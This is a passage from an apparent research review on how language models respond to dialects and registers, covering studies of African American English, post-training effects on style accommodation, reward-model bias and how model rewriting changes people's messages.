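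Models can also show a preference without writing anything. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on tweets in African American English. The researchers split each tweet in two and had each model choose between the original ending and a standard English translation of it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

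All six models also gave the standard endings a higher probability, even after an opening in African American English. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote the standard endings, and another model's tidy prose is probably easier to predict than a tweet, whatever the dialect. When the models had to choose between the endings, only Gemma 3 preferred the African American English one, choosing it 63.4 per cent of the time. That preference may not be reliable, because Gemma 3 chose the African American English ending only 42.9 per cent of the time on a separate set of 2,000 tweets.

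A model may also fail to recognise which variety a user is writing. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, asked 17 models to identify nine national varieties of English from artificial conversations. The best were right about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, recognised Canadian English only 33 per cent of the time and mistook it for American English nearly as often. Many people would struggle to tell the two apart in writing, but confusing varieties has consequences when words differ in meaning. For example, a shopping assistant that takes a British user for an American could offer trousers when the user asks for red pants, meaning underwear.

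### What speakers want

A model that recognises a user's dialect may or may not be right to answer in it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, a personal assistant, and software that completes the user's emails or text messages. For each, respondents could choose standard English, African American English, automatic adaptation to the user, or a switch that the user controls.

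Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Standard English was especially popular for email, while automatic adaptation was more acceptable for text messages. In both cases the software would be completing a message to somebody else, so respondents may have been thinking of the recipient, who is usually a friend for a text but may well be an employer for an email. Other participants in the project might answer differently about the same assistant if they knew who would read the message, but the survey didn't vary the reader.

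*DialectLLM* (Oh et al.) examined how much of a variety of English a model's reply should contain. It started from an atlas of 235 grammatical features found in varieties of English around the world. Native speakers, linguists where possible, marked which features people in their country use and which ones a model should use. They rejected up to 90 per cent of the features for model replies, depending on the variety. All of them said that people commonly use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model shouldn't.

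Oh and colleagues then wrote each reply in two versions. One used only the grammar that the annotators had approved for models, and the other used grammar typical of users. For each of six varieties of English, a new group of three native speakers compared the two. On average, they preferred the version limited to approved grammar in 80.65 per cent of pairs and the other in 4.23 per cent. The preference was strongest for Irish English, at 99 per cent, and weakest for Indian English, at 53 per cent.

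Both versions used the vocabulary and spelling of the speaker's own variety, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer either to a standard American reply. The six varieties are also national, and a preference for Australian spelling may be weak evidence of how African Americans would like a chatbot to write.

*Finding A Voice* (2025) tested chatbots that answered African American users in text or speech, with different amounts of dialect. Users gave poor ratings to text chatbots that used strong dialect. The best spoken chatbot combined an African American accent with standard wording, and did better on every measure than the one with a standard accent. People may therefore welcome a familiar accent from a chatbot without wanting it to write in their dialect.

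Users may also expect a chatbot to sound like a reference book. That expectation could come from years of hearing that standard English is the proper language for serious matters.

### Exclusion and caricature

The case against a uniform standard style is strongest when software changes a person's own words. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use the writing tools in Google Docs and ChatGPT. The tools failed to recognise names and expressions common in Black communities, and the participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating. Many also valued the tools for making their writing look more professional.

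Answering a question in standard English takes less away from the user than rewriting their message, because their own words stay as they were. Users may not mind the standard English, but they are still excluded if the model understands them less well, since a wrong answer is no use to them. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* cites research in which almost all of the widely used models tested were less reliable on reasoning questions in African American English than on the same questions in standard English.

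The argument against having models imitate a user's dialect is that they do it badly. Fleisig and colleagues also told the models to match the style of each message. Native speakers thought this made GPT-3.5's replies show less understanding of the messages, and rated them 9 per cent more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but were rated 18 per cent more stereotyping. A Nigerian participant was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found some "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy.

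In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) measured the exaggeration more precisely. They asked three models from 2024 for thousands of tweets in African American English and compared them with real tweets. The table shows how many times each feature appeared per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
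|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Double negatives | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, and habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o mini used "ain't" half as often as people did, and habitual "be" twice as often. Because each model overused one well-known marker and underused the other, a total over all the features could make either model look about right.

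Dunlap and McCoy also asked the models to play an African American from a particular city and tell their life story. They read ten stories from each model and found absent fathers, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out. These themes were mostly missing from the tweets, where the prompt named the dialect and suggested everyday topics. So the stereotypes seem to come more from asking for a Black person's life story than from the dialect itself.

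Other tests gave better results. Sandoval and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B several real examples before asking them to continue interviews and tweets in African American English. Without the examples, the models often ignored the instructions or refused. Then 228 Black Americans rated the model and human responses without knowing which were which. On a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, they gave GPT-4o mini's interview answers 1.01 and the real answers 0.39.

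A model that scores higher than real speakers may be using more dialect than people do when they talk, as a caricature does. On average, though, the annotators didn't find the interview answers mocking or offensive. Llama's tweets were the clearest exception, averaging 0.14 for mockery compared with −0.79 for the real tweets. An annotator strongly considered one of Mixtral's answers mocking: "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?" It spells out an accent instead of using the dialect's grammar.

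Changing a model internally may also help. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated how a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) differ between a tweet in African American English and its standard translation, then added the average difference to the activations while the model wrote. Three native speakers compared the altered and original models' continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They flagged 5 per cent of the altered model's continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35 per cent of the original model's. The three were members of the research team, so an outside panel should repeat the test.

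Even if models imitated dialects better, it would still be unclear when they should do so. De Timmerman and colleagues think that a model should adapt without instructions, because otherwise the people these systems already serve worst have to do the extra work of asking. But when a tool produced African American English unprompted, Basoah and colleagues' participants felt that it was making assumptions about them and wondered where those assumptions came from. A switch, which many in the survey chose, avoids that problem and suits a chatbot's replies well, though it takes a little effort to use. When a model edits a draft, it can leave the writer's dialect alone unless the writer asks for a change, which requires neither a switch nor a guess about who the writer is.

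### Why mirroring can be strong and adaptation weak

These results are consistent with the finding that ChatGPT picks up its users' wording more than people pick up each other's, because a model can reuse someone's words without writing in their dialect. Suppose a user writes, "my sister be working nights and don't nobody watch her kids. what can she do?" A model might answer, "If your sister works nights and nobody can watch her kids, she could look for overnight childcare." The reply would score highly for convergence on nouns because it repeats "sister", "nights" and "kids", but it contains none of the user's dialect grammar.

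A model can repeat a noun by copying it from the conversation, and the topic usually calls for that noun anyway. To use habitual "be" in a new sentence, the model has to apply a grammatical rule only where the meaning fits. "She be working nights" describes a routine, so it would be wrong for someone who is working only tonight.

The replies in the study by Fleisig and colleagues fit this explanation. For most varieties, the features that GPT-3.5 kept were distinctive words, often repeated from the user's message. For example, it mentioned the Kenyan grilled meat *nyama choma* because the user had, and corrected the spelling. Nineteen of the Kenyan messages left out an article, as in "all I wish you is happy stay", but only one reply did.

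The same explanation may account for part of the class results. The models did best on features that can carry over from an opening into the next sentence, such as first-person pronouns, and worse on word length, which depends on many separate choices of new words.

The measures also differ. ChatGPT's convergence scores measure whether it responds to its users' wording, while feature retention and the comparison with the ending the person wrote measure how close a model gets to the writer's style.

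The studies also differ in their human comparisons. The mirroring studies compared models with people in conversation, who often speak the same variety as each other. An English person answering a letter from Jamaica would probably repeat its names and places but keep to their own grammar, and might seem rude if they tried patois. Fleisig and colleagues didn't have people answer the same messages, so their results can't show that GPT-3.5 adapted less to dialect than a human stranger would. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models to speak as the next person in the interview, so the real speakers were a fair comparison, and the models used less of the dialect than those speakers did.

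## The default register and the training that produces it

Most chatbots answer ordinary requests in standard English, with more nouns, longer words and fewer conversational features than people's writing. Base models usually come closer to the range of styles people use, which suggests that much of the default style comes from post-training. In October 2026, researchers traced it through the separate stages of post-training.

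### What the default looks like

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, continue 500-word passages of human text for another 500 words. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participle clauses ("She wrote to the manager, hoping for an extension") two to five times as often as people did. These models used nominalisations, which turn verbs or adjectives into nouns ("the postponement of the deadline"), 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

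Both constructions pack information into a sentence. Nominalisations also make it less personal because they can leave out the people involved, as when "they put the meeting off and everyone got annoyed" becomes "the postponement of the meeting caused general annoyance".

Milička and colleagues found a similar tendency on Biber's dimensions when 16 models continued English texts from many genres. Most of the models moved the texts towards the informational end of the first dimension. All of them moved the texts towards explicit reference, which means spelling out what a phrase refers to instead of relying on words such as "here" and "yesterday". They were better at keeping a text as narrative as it had been. The models are fairly old, with release dates from June 2023 to February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025, *AI Brown and AI Koditex*).

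One of the texts is a memoir whose author used to answer "Hope so!" to avoid promising anything. The original and the continuation by the base version of Llama 3.1 405B both keep the same chatty, self-mocking voice. In GPT-4.5's continuation, hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving", and a husband falls ill with a virus.

Nieth and colleagues described details of a situation, such as who was talking and about what, and left the model to find the right register, rather than giving it a long opening whose style it could copy. They asked seven instruction-tuned open models from 2024 and 2025 for conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports. In every register, each model's texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. Including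 up to three human examples in the prompt sometimes reduced the difference between model and human texts, but never eliminated it.

Conversation is a severe test because the human texts were transcripts of spontaneous speech. A person inventing such a transcript from a description of the speakers would probably tidy it up too, though Nieth and colleagues didn't test this. But the models also used longer words than people in all five registers, and nearly always more nominalisations and participle clauses, so the difficulty of imitating speech can't explain the whole pattern. People's writing can shift in the same direction when they use a model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays by people working alone.

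The models' style was further from people's in Czech than in English. Milička and colleagues combined each model's shifts on all the dimensions into one score, relative to how much human texts vary between their first and second parts. Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech score, which was about as bad as the worst English scores. The Czech score covers eight dimensions instead of six, which makes it somewhat worse, but not by enough to explain the gap. Czech makes up a tiny share of most models' training text, so they have had far less chance to learn its registers.

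### Base models and prompts

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts in the English benchmark. Its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the first part of a human text differs from the second. Davinci-002, a much older base model from OpenAI, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most of the other models failed. Reinhart and colleagues also found that base Llama models were closer to human writing than the instruction-tuned versions. The comparison wasn't possible in Czech because the base models didn't produce usable text.

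Writing in human registers is different from responding to a partner as people do. On the second, the instruction-tuned models in Blevins and colleagues' dialogue experiments were often closer to the human level.

The benchmark also gave the two kinds of model different prompts. A base model received only the text, while an instruction-tuned model was told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Some of the difference could come from that instruction.

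Prompts can change a model's style. Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The model's English was then closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own English with the short prompt. The style that users see as natural to a chatbot therefore comes partly from instructions they never see.

### From stage to stage

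Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which stage of post-training made the difference, so Kou and colleagues tested ten series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025. The researchers also had the base model for seven of the series.

After the imitation stage, these series go through a preference stage that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the other, without training a separate model to predict the judges' preferences (a reward model). Most of the series are then trained with rewards that a computer can check.

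Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties: British, Australian, African American and Appalachian English, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. They also wrote an informal and a formal version of each request in standard English. The table shows the convergence ratio for OLMo 2 7B, a 2024 model. A ratio of 0 means the variety or register of the request made no difference to the reply, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

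| Feature of the request | Base model, transcript | Base model, chat template | After imitation | After preference training | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Informal register | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| African American English | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

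The response to British spelling fell by about a third after imitation and then by half after preference training. By that point, users who wrote formally still got somewhat more formal answers, with a ratio of 0.141, but writing casually had almost no effect.

The base model has two columns because it has no chat mode, so the researchers had to present the request as a text to continue. They used either a transcript of a conversation between a user and "a helpful assistant" or the template that the later versions use for chats. The ratio for informal register is 0.023 with the transcript and 0.413 with the template. The transcript may have prompted the model to write the way it expects an assistant to write. The base model had never learned the template, so it may have carried on in the user's voice.

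The effect of the imitation stage is therefore hard to judge. Compared with the transcript figure, OLMo 2 7B was slightly more responsive to informality after imitation, but compared with the template figure, it had lost nearly all of its response. Kou and colleagues tested six model series, presenting the request to each base model in three ways. Only three series showed a smaller response to spelling under all three presentations, and only three showed a smaller response to informality.

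The evidence is better for the preference stage because the template was the same before and after it. At this stage, the response to informality fell in all ten series, and the response to British spelling fell in nine. Twelve other model families, most with only the base and final versions available, also responded less to informality in the final version than in the base version, and nine of them responded less to British spelling.

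Post-training had less dialect to remove. Even the base version of OLMo 2 7B reached at most 0.022 for African American English, when it continued the request as plain text. However, a program had rewritten those requests into dialect. With 225 real tweets in African American English and their standard translations, the same base model reached 0.150 in the chat template, and 0.009 after preference training. The rewritten requests may therefore understate how readily base models pick up dialect, although the figure for the tweets was again close to zero with the transcript.

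Kou and colleagues pre-registered a prediction that the preference stage would widen the gap between the response to prestigious features, such as British spelling, and the response to stigmatised varieties. Instead, the gap shrank in all ten series, because the response to prestigious features fell while the response to stigmatised varieties was already near zero. The base model of OLMo 2 7B already responded more to prestigious varieties than to stigmatised ones, so that difference must come from its original training text.

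They had also expected models to answer dialect speakers more formally than they answer users who write informal standard English. After preference training, the replies to dialect speakers were, if anything, slightly less formal.

### Chatbots in use

On 2 October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests, in all their versions, to five commercial chatbots. This is the most recent test of adaptation to dialect, although some of the models were many months old by then. The table shows the chatbots' convergence ratios.

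| Chatbot | Informal register | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

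Like the open models, the chatbots hardly responded to informality or African American English. Four of them responded to British spelling about as much as the base version of OLMo 2 7B did, so commercial post-training does not necessarily remove this response, or may restore it.

Nigerian Pidgin is the clear exception. Kimi K2.5's replies differed half as much as the requests did, and all five chatbots responded to Pidgin more than any of the post-trained open models did. Kou and colleagues take this as evidence that models need not standardise a stigmatised variety. They don't explain the exception, but the chatbots may treat Pidgin as a separate language, since it has its own grammatical words, such as *dey* and *don*. They might then answer Pidgin in Pidgin, as they would answer French in French, without adapting to dialects in general.

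Each chatbot answered each request only once, without the system prompt an app would normally add. ChatGPT's style in particular may be different for ordinary users.

### The ability remains

Post-training changes models' default style more than their ability to write in other styles. Kou and colleagues told three preference-trained models that the user wrote in African American English and asked them to reply in the same variety. OLMo 2 7B then used the variety's features at 0.567 times their rate in real tweets, compared with 0.009 times in its default replies. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.588 and OLMo 3 7B reached 0.411. For Singlish, OLMo 2 7B reached 0.288 times the rate in text messages from Singapore.

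These figures are averages over several features. They count any overused feature as matching the real rate, so they can't show the kind of exaggeration that Dunlap and McCoy found in "ain't". OLMo 2 7B used only three of the five main features at least half as often as they appear in real tweets.

The model also seems to adopt a variety only when the instruction names it. When the model was told only to match the user's style and register, its ratio for African American English rose from 0.001 to 0.003, while its ratio for British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104. A user who writes in dialect and asks for a matching style will probably still get standard English.

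Changing a model's internal activations reduced exaggeration in African American English, and it can also make a model write for a different reader. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a program to write up the same events for different readers and in different tones. For example, a restaurant "altered the reservation time" in the text for specialists and "changed the time for tables" in the text for children. The researchers added the average difference in activations for child-friendly text to those of a small Llama model while it answered 20 requests for specialist text.

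Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, found the altered text more child-friendly than the model's ordinary answer in 18 of the 20 cases. The child-friendly change did better than a random change of the same size in 19 cases. But five of the altered texts contained visible flaws, and no children or parents read any of them. When applied to tone, the same technique produced only one flawed text in 152. The experiments show that an instruction-tuned model still has an internal distinction between readers that can affect its wording, but not that it uses this distinction well when a user merely mentions who the reader is.

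### The matching bonus

Training could make one model slightly more likely to use a Singaporean user's grammar and another slightly less likely, yet both could still write the same standard English to everyone because the changes are too small to show in their replies. Kou and colleagues therefore looked at how each training stage changed the probability of particular replies.

They took a model's standard reply and rewrote it in the user's variety, changing nothing else. In their example, the standard reply has "your sister, who keeps dragging you", and the matched reply has "your sister, who keep dragging you". For each reply, they calculated:

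change = (log probability after the stage − log probability before it) / number of tokens

They did this once with the dialect request in front of the reply and once with its standard twin. The matching bonus compares the two:

matching bonus = (change for matched reply − change for standard reply, after the dialect request) − (change for matched reply − change for standard reply, after the standard request)

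Suppose that after the dialect request, the change is −0.05 for the dialect reply and +0.01 for the standard reply, a difference of −0.06. After the standard request, the changes for the same two replies are −0.03 and +0.01, a difference of −0.04. The bonus is −0.06 − (−0.04) = −0.02. The training stage made dialect less likely for both users, but more so for the one who writes in dialect. Without subtracting the second difference, the result would mostly show that the stage discouraged dialect in general.

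For the preference stage of OLMo 2 7B, the bonus was −0.018 for African American English, −0.007 for Singlish, 0.002 for British spelling and 0.001 for Australian spelling. Only the figure for African American English is clearly different from zero. It applies to every token, so over a 100-token reply, the odds of the matched reply against the standard one ended up at about a sixth of what they would have been if they had changed for the dialect user as they did for the other user. This hardly affects what the model writes, because the matched reply was already so improbable.

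The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten series, while British and Australian spelling showed no detectable penalty in nine. Kou and colleagues describe this contrast as preference training favouring matching the prestigious spellings, but it comes more from a penalty on dialect than from a reward for writing "colour" to a British user.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, because its preference stage favoured matching every variety, Singlish most of all. That stage also raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, which include dialect replies. After Kou and colleagues adjusted for each reply's length and its probability before the preference stage, the contrast favoured the two spellings over African American English and Singlish in all ten series, by 0.020 per token on average. The imitation stage showed a similar contrast in the four series they tested,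 so the contrast isn't unique to preference training.

However, the adjusted comparison was not pre-registered. The pre-registered analysis found a contrast in the same direction in nine of the ten series, but it was statistically clear in only two, and the average across all ten was not clearly different from zero. The result is better treated as a hypothesis to test on new models than as an established pattern.

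Prestige may not be the cause either, because the prestigious features in the comparison are spellings and the stigmatised ones are mostly grammar and vocabulary. Training may discourage changes to grammar more than changes to spelling, whoever uses them. Kou and colleagues reply that British spelling and Singlish particles such as "lah" both involve individual words, and that the bonus had opposite signs for them in seven of the ten series. But adding a particle changes a sentence more than replacing "color" with "colour" does. A fairer test would compare British spellings with a stigmatised spelling such as "draggin".

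The preference-training data don't obviously explain why training would discourage dialect. Dialect features appeared in at most 0.81 per cent of the requests for OLMo 2 7B, and when they did, the better and worse answers contained about the same amount of dialect, so the people or models rating the answers had almost no dialect to reject. A general preference for polished answers could have been enough to discourage it.

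### Reward models

Where developers do train a separate reward model, its scores may favour one variety of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that can score answers this way, all from 2024 or earlier. They took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used programs to translate the requests and answers into African American English.

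After the translation, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model gave a higher score to refusing a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, but when the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave a higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also scored answers translated into African American English lower than the originals, even when the request was in the same dialect. Training with these scores would teach an assistant to answer dialect in standard English. The assistants in Kou and colleagues' tests do this, although they were trained without a separate reward model.

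The translations may be part of the problem. The programs changed spelling to suggest pronunciation, and one translated answer offers to look at test results if the user will "uploat" them. A reward model could give this answer a low score because the word looks like a typing error. In an earlier test of the spelling program, students who spoke the variety rated its translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

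The results were quite different for 2,365 human-written texts in African American English, mostly tweets, paired with human translations into standard English. Nine of the models gave the dialect originals higher scores, six favoured the standard translations, and two showed no clear difference. One of the nine, Tülu 2 7B, was also among the ten series that Kou and colleagues tested, where it had a negative matching bonus for African American English. Tweets aren't answers to questions, so this test gives little evidence of how the models would score a chatbot's reply. But the bias that Mire and colleagues found in the translated answers may be smaller, or absent in some models, when real speakers wrote the dialect.

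### Training a model to match its user

If dialect is so rare in the training data, adding more of it might restore the response. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from 2025, with extra pairs in which the better answer was in the user's dialect and the worse one in standard English. Adding 20,000 pairs (14 per cent of the total) made no detectable difference, which contradicted another of their predictions, that the response would rise steadily with the number of pairs. Adding 60,000 (a third of the total) raised the convergence ratio by an average of 0.043, measured on dialect features absent from the added pairs.

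The model had mostly learned to use dialect rather than adapt to its users. It used some dialect with people who wrote standard English, and up to nine times as much Singlish as its Singlish users did. The added pairs only rewarded dialect, so the model couldn't learn from them when to stop using it.

To correct this, Kou and colleagues designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which come in three kinds:

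- For a dialect user, an answer with about as much dialect as the user's request is better than a standard one.
- For the same user, that answer is also better than one with dialect in every sentence.
- For a user who writes standard English, the standard answer is better than the one full of dialect.

The table compares these pairs with the ones that only reward dialect. It also includes a version of the second set that Kou and colleagues rebuilt with the improved program they had used for the calibrated pairs. Each figure is the difference from a model given the same number of extra pairs without dialect.

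| Added pairs | Convergence ratio | Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | The same, when a user asks for standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect rewarded, original version | 0.043 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Dialect rewarded, rebuilt version | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |
| Calibrated pairs | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Calibrated pairs, without the penalty for dialect in every sentence | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |

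The calibrated pairs raised the ratio four times as much as the original pairs, but the rebuilt pairs raised it slightly more, so most of that advantage came from the program. Unlike the rebuilt pairs, the calibrated pairs also stopped the model from answering in dialect when people wrote standard English. The model still followed instructions as well as before. Training the model only to imitate the matched answers had no effect, so it seems to have needed the comparison with worse answers.

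The model met only two of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues had set before seeing the results, those for its gain in convergence and for following instructions. It failed the criterion for matching the amount of dialect the user writes. Its replies in African American English contained only 0.17 times as much dialect as the requests, no better than with the original pairs. In Singlish the ratio was much better, at 0.79, but the runs with the original pairs varied too much to establish an improvement.

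The calibrated model also did not adjust enough when the same user wrote more or less dialect. The criterion was strange, because it required a steeper adjustment than that of the model with the original pairs, which was steep because that model wildly overshot. Still, the calibrated model's Singlish rose by only about a fifth as much as the user's.

The last failure matters more to users. When asked for standard English, the model trained with dialect pairs still used dialect more often than the one trained without them. A person who chats in Singlish and then asks for a cover letter would have to check it for stray particles.

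The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from 2025. The calibrated pairs raised its convergence ratio by 0.017, just short of the 0.02 that Kou and colleagues required, while the pairs that only rewarded dialect raised it by 0.154. They trained this model differently, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, so its size may not explain the weaker result. They also did not ask speakers of any variety whether they liked the new replies, and many of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed preferred standard English or a switch they could control.

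## How rewriting changes a person's message

Many people draft a message and have a model rewrite it before they send it, which is often called polishing. The model usually changes much more than the grammar. It tends to make the message more formal and less personal, and sometimes changes its meaning. Asking the model to keep the writer's voice only partly prevents this. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

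### From draft to polished text

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to improve a person's post about their recent break-up while preserving its meaning. GPT-5.4 changed the opening from "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9", and changed "I'm absolutely broken" to "Even so, I am absolutely broken". The writer had called the former boyfriend "the main person I talk to everyday", and GPT-5.4 changed "talk" to "talked". This corrected the grammar, but the present tense may have shown that the writer wasn't yet used to the break-up.

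This was one of 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts, transcribed interviews and written recollections. In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite them, then compared the versions on 13 measures of style. Each measure moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent, while commas rose by two thirds. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common, and words such as "because" became rarer.

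The table shows the average size of the changes under three instructions, in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve", preserving the author's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third. The increases in emotional words and in word length shrank by more than half, but the models cut first-person pronouns almost as much as they did without the instruction.

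Contractions fell most in the transcribed speech and rose slightly in the written recollections, which were already fairly formal. The models may therefore be moving texts towards the same middling register, making informal texts more formal and formal ones less so.

### Emails at a fictional company

Unlike these stories, an email has to influence a particular person. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 600 emails from a game in which the player works in human resources at a fictional company. In five scenarios, the player has to refuse a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm, reconcile two feuding colleagues, persuade a new father to give up working from home, find out why a senior engineer is unhappy, and get an investor's son to reflect on his failings before the company rehires him. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played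 the recipients and judged whether each email succeeded.

Gemini 3 Flash scored the emails for empathy and formality on scales from 1 to 7. The models' emails were mostly both formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more like their own. The emails furthest from that style changed the most. One player had told the feuding colleagues, "if you two don't work together, you're both fired." The rewrite opened warmly and scored 4.2 points higher for formality. Such a rewrite can hide a sender's hostility from the recipient. The scores are only a rough guide, since two people checked them on four emails.

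People's emails succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time. Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, succeeded 48 and 54 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as people, at 22 to 28 per cent.

Messages that a person drafted and a model rewrote often did better than messages written by either alone. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40 per cent of the time when they wrote the email themselves, and nearly 100 per cent when they rewrote a person's draft. The better models usually gained less, although Qwen 3 gained 55 percentage points in the scenario with the unhappy engineer.

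Nguyen and colleagues think the combination worked because GPT-4o prefers a moderate amount of tact, which they also scored from 1 to 7. In the private office scenario, the emails it preferred most scored between 3.17 and 3.83. People's emails averaged 3.04, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's averaged 4.28. Claude's rewrites of people's emails averaged 3.89, which is closer to that range than either but still slightly above it.

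All these success rates measure what persuaded GPT-4o, which may not persuade an engineer who wants an office. Three other model judges also preferred the best models' emails to people's, but they disagreed about when a rewritten draft beat an email the model wrote alone. When the models had to write emails as short as people's, Kimi K2's success rate fell to 30 per cent and Qwen 3's to 14 per cent. People's success rate in that comparison was only 6 per cent, although their emails hadn't changed, so its results are hard to compare with the main ones.

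The players also had nothing at stake. One answered the request for an office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem", and some grew annoyed after failing repeatedly. Someone writing to a real colleague would probably take more care, so people may need a model's help less than they did in the game.

### What model judges like

If companies use models to sort and answer their email, writers will have a reason to tailor their emails to those models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared the verdicts of models of different sizes and ages on which emails succeeded. More capable models' verdicts matched more often, but even the highest agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

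In three of the five scenarios, the stronger judges preferred more tactful emails and the weaker judges preferred blunter ones. In one of these, the engineer who wants an office will earn $200,000, up from $150,000 in his last job. Weaker judges favored an email that mentioned this increase, while Gemini 3 Flash judged it slightly condescending and GPT-5.2 judged it risky.

Nguyen and colleagues agree with the stronger judges, and their scale gives the lowest score for tact to any email that mentions the engineer's pay. In this scenario, the finding that stronger models prefer tact therefore partly restates that they favor emails that don't mention salary. But the player's instructions describe the higher salary as a trade-off for the lack of an office, and nobody asked real employees whether they would mind hearing about it. The stronger models may share a preference without being better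 at predicting how people react.

### When a curt email is right

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the kind of email that models tend not to write. They asked Qwen3 30B, a 2025 model, to rewrite model-written emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it curt emails written by people, and then more of its rewrites were cold and informal enough.

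Even with the examples, people's curt emails remained improbable to the model. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 10.8, compared with 2.4 for the model's own. The test covered only one model, and some of the human emails were abusive. Developers have good reason to train a model not to write abusive emails.

But a curt email is sometimes the right one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a customer whose complaint may get through a company's bureaucracy only if it is very strongly worded. In their scale for the email to the investor's son, they also class a soft, apologetic tone as tactless because it plays down a serious mistake. Someone who asks a model to polish a third complaint about the same missing refund may get back a courteous message that is easy to ignore.

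### Whether the meaning survives

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested whether rewriting changes what people say as well as how they say it. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

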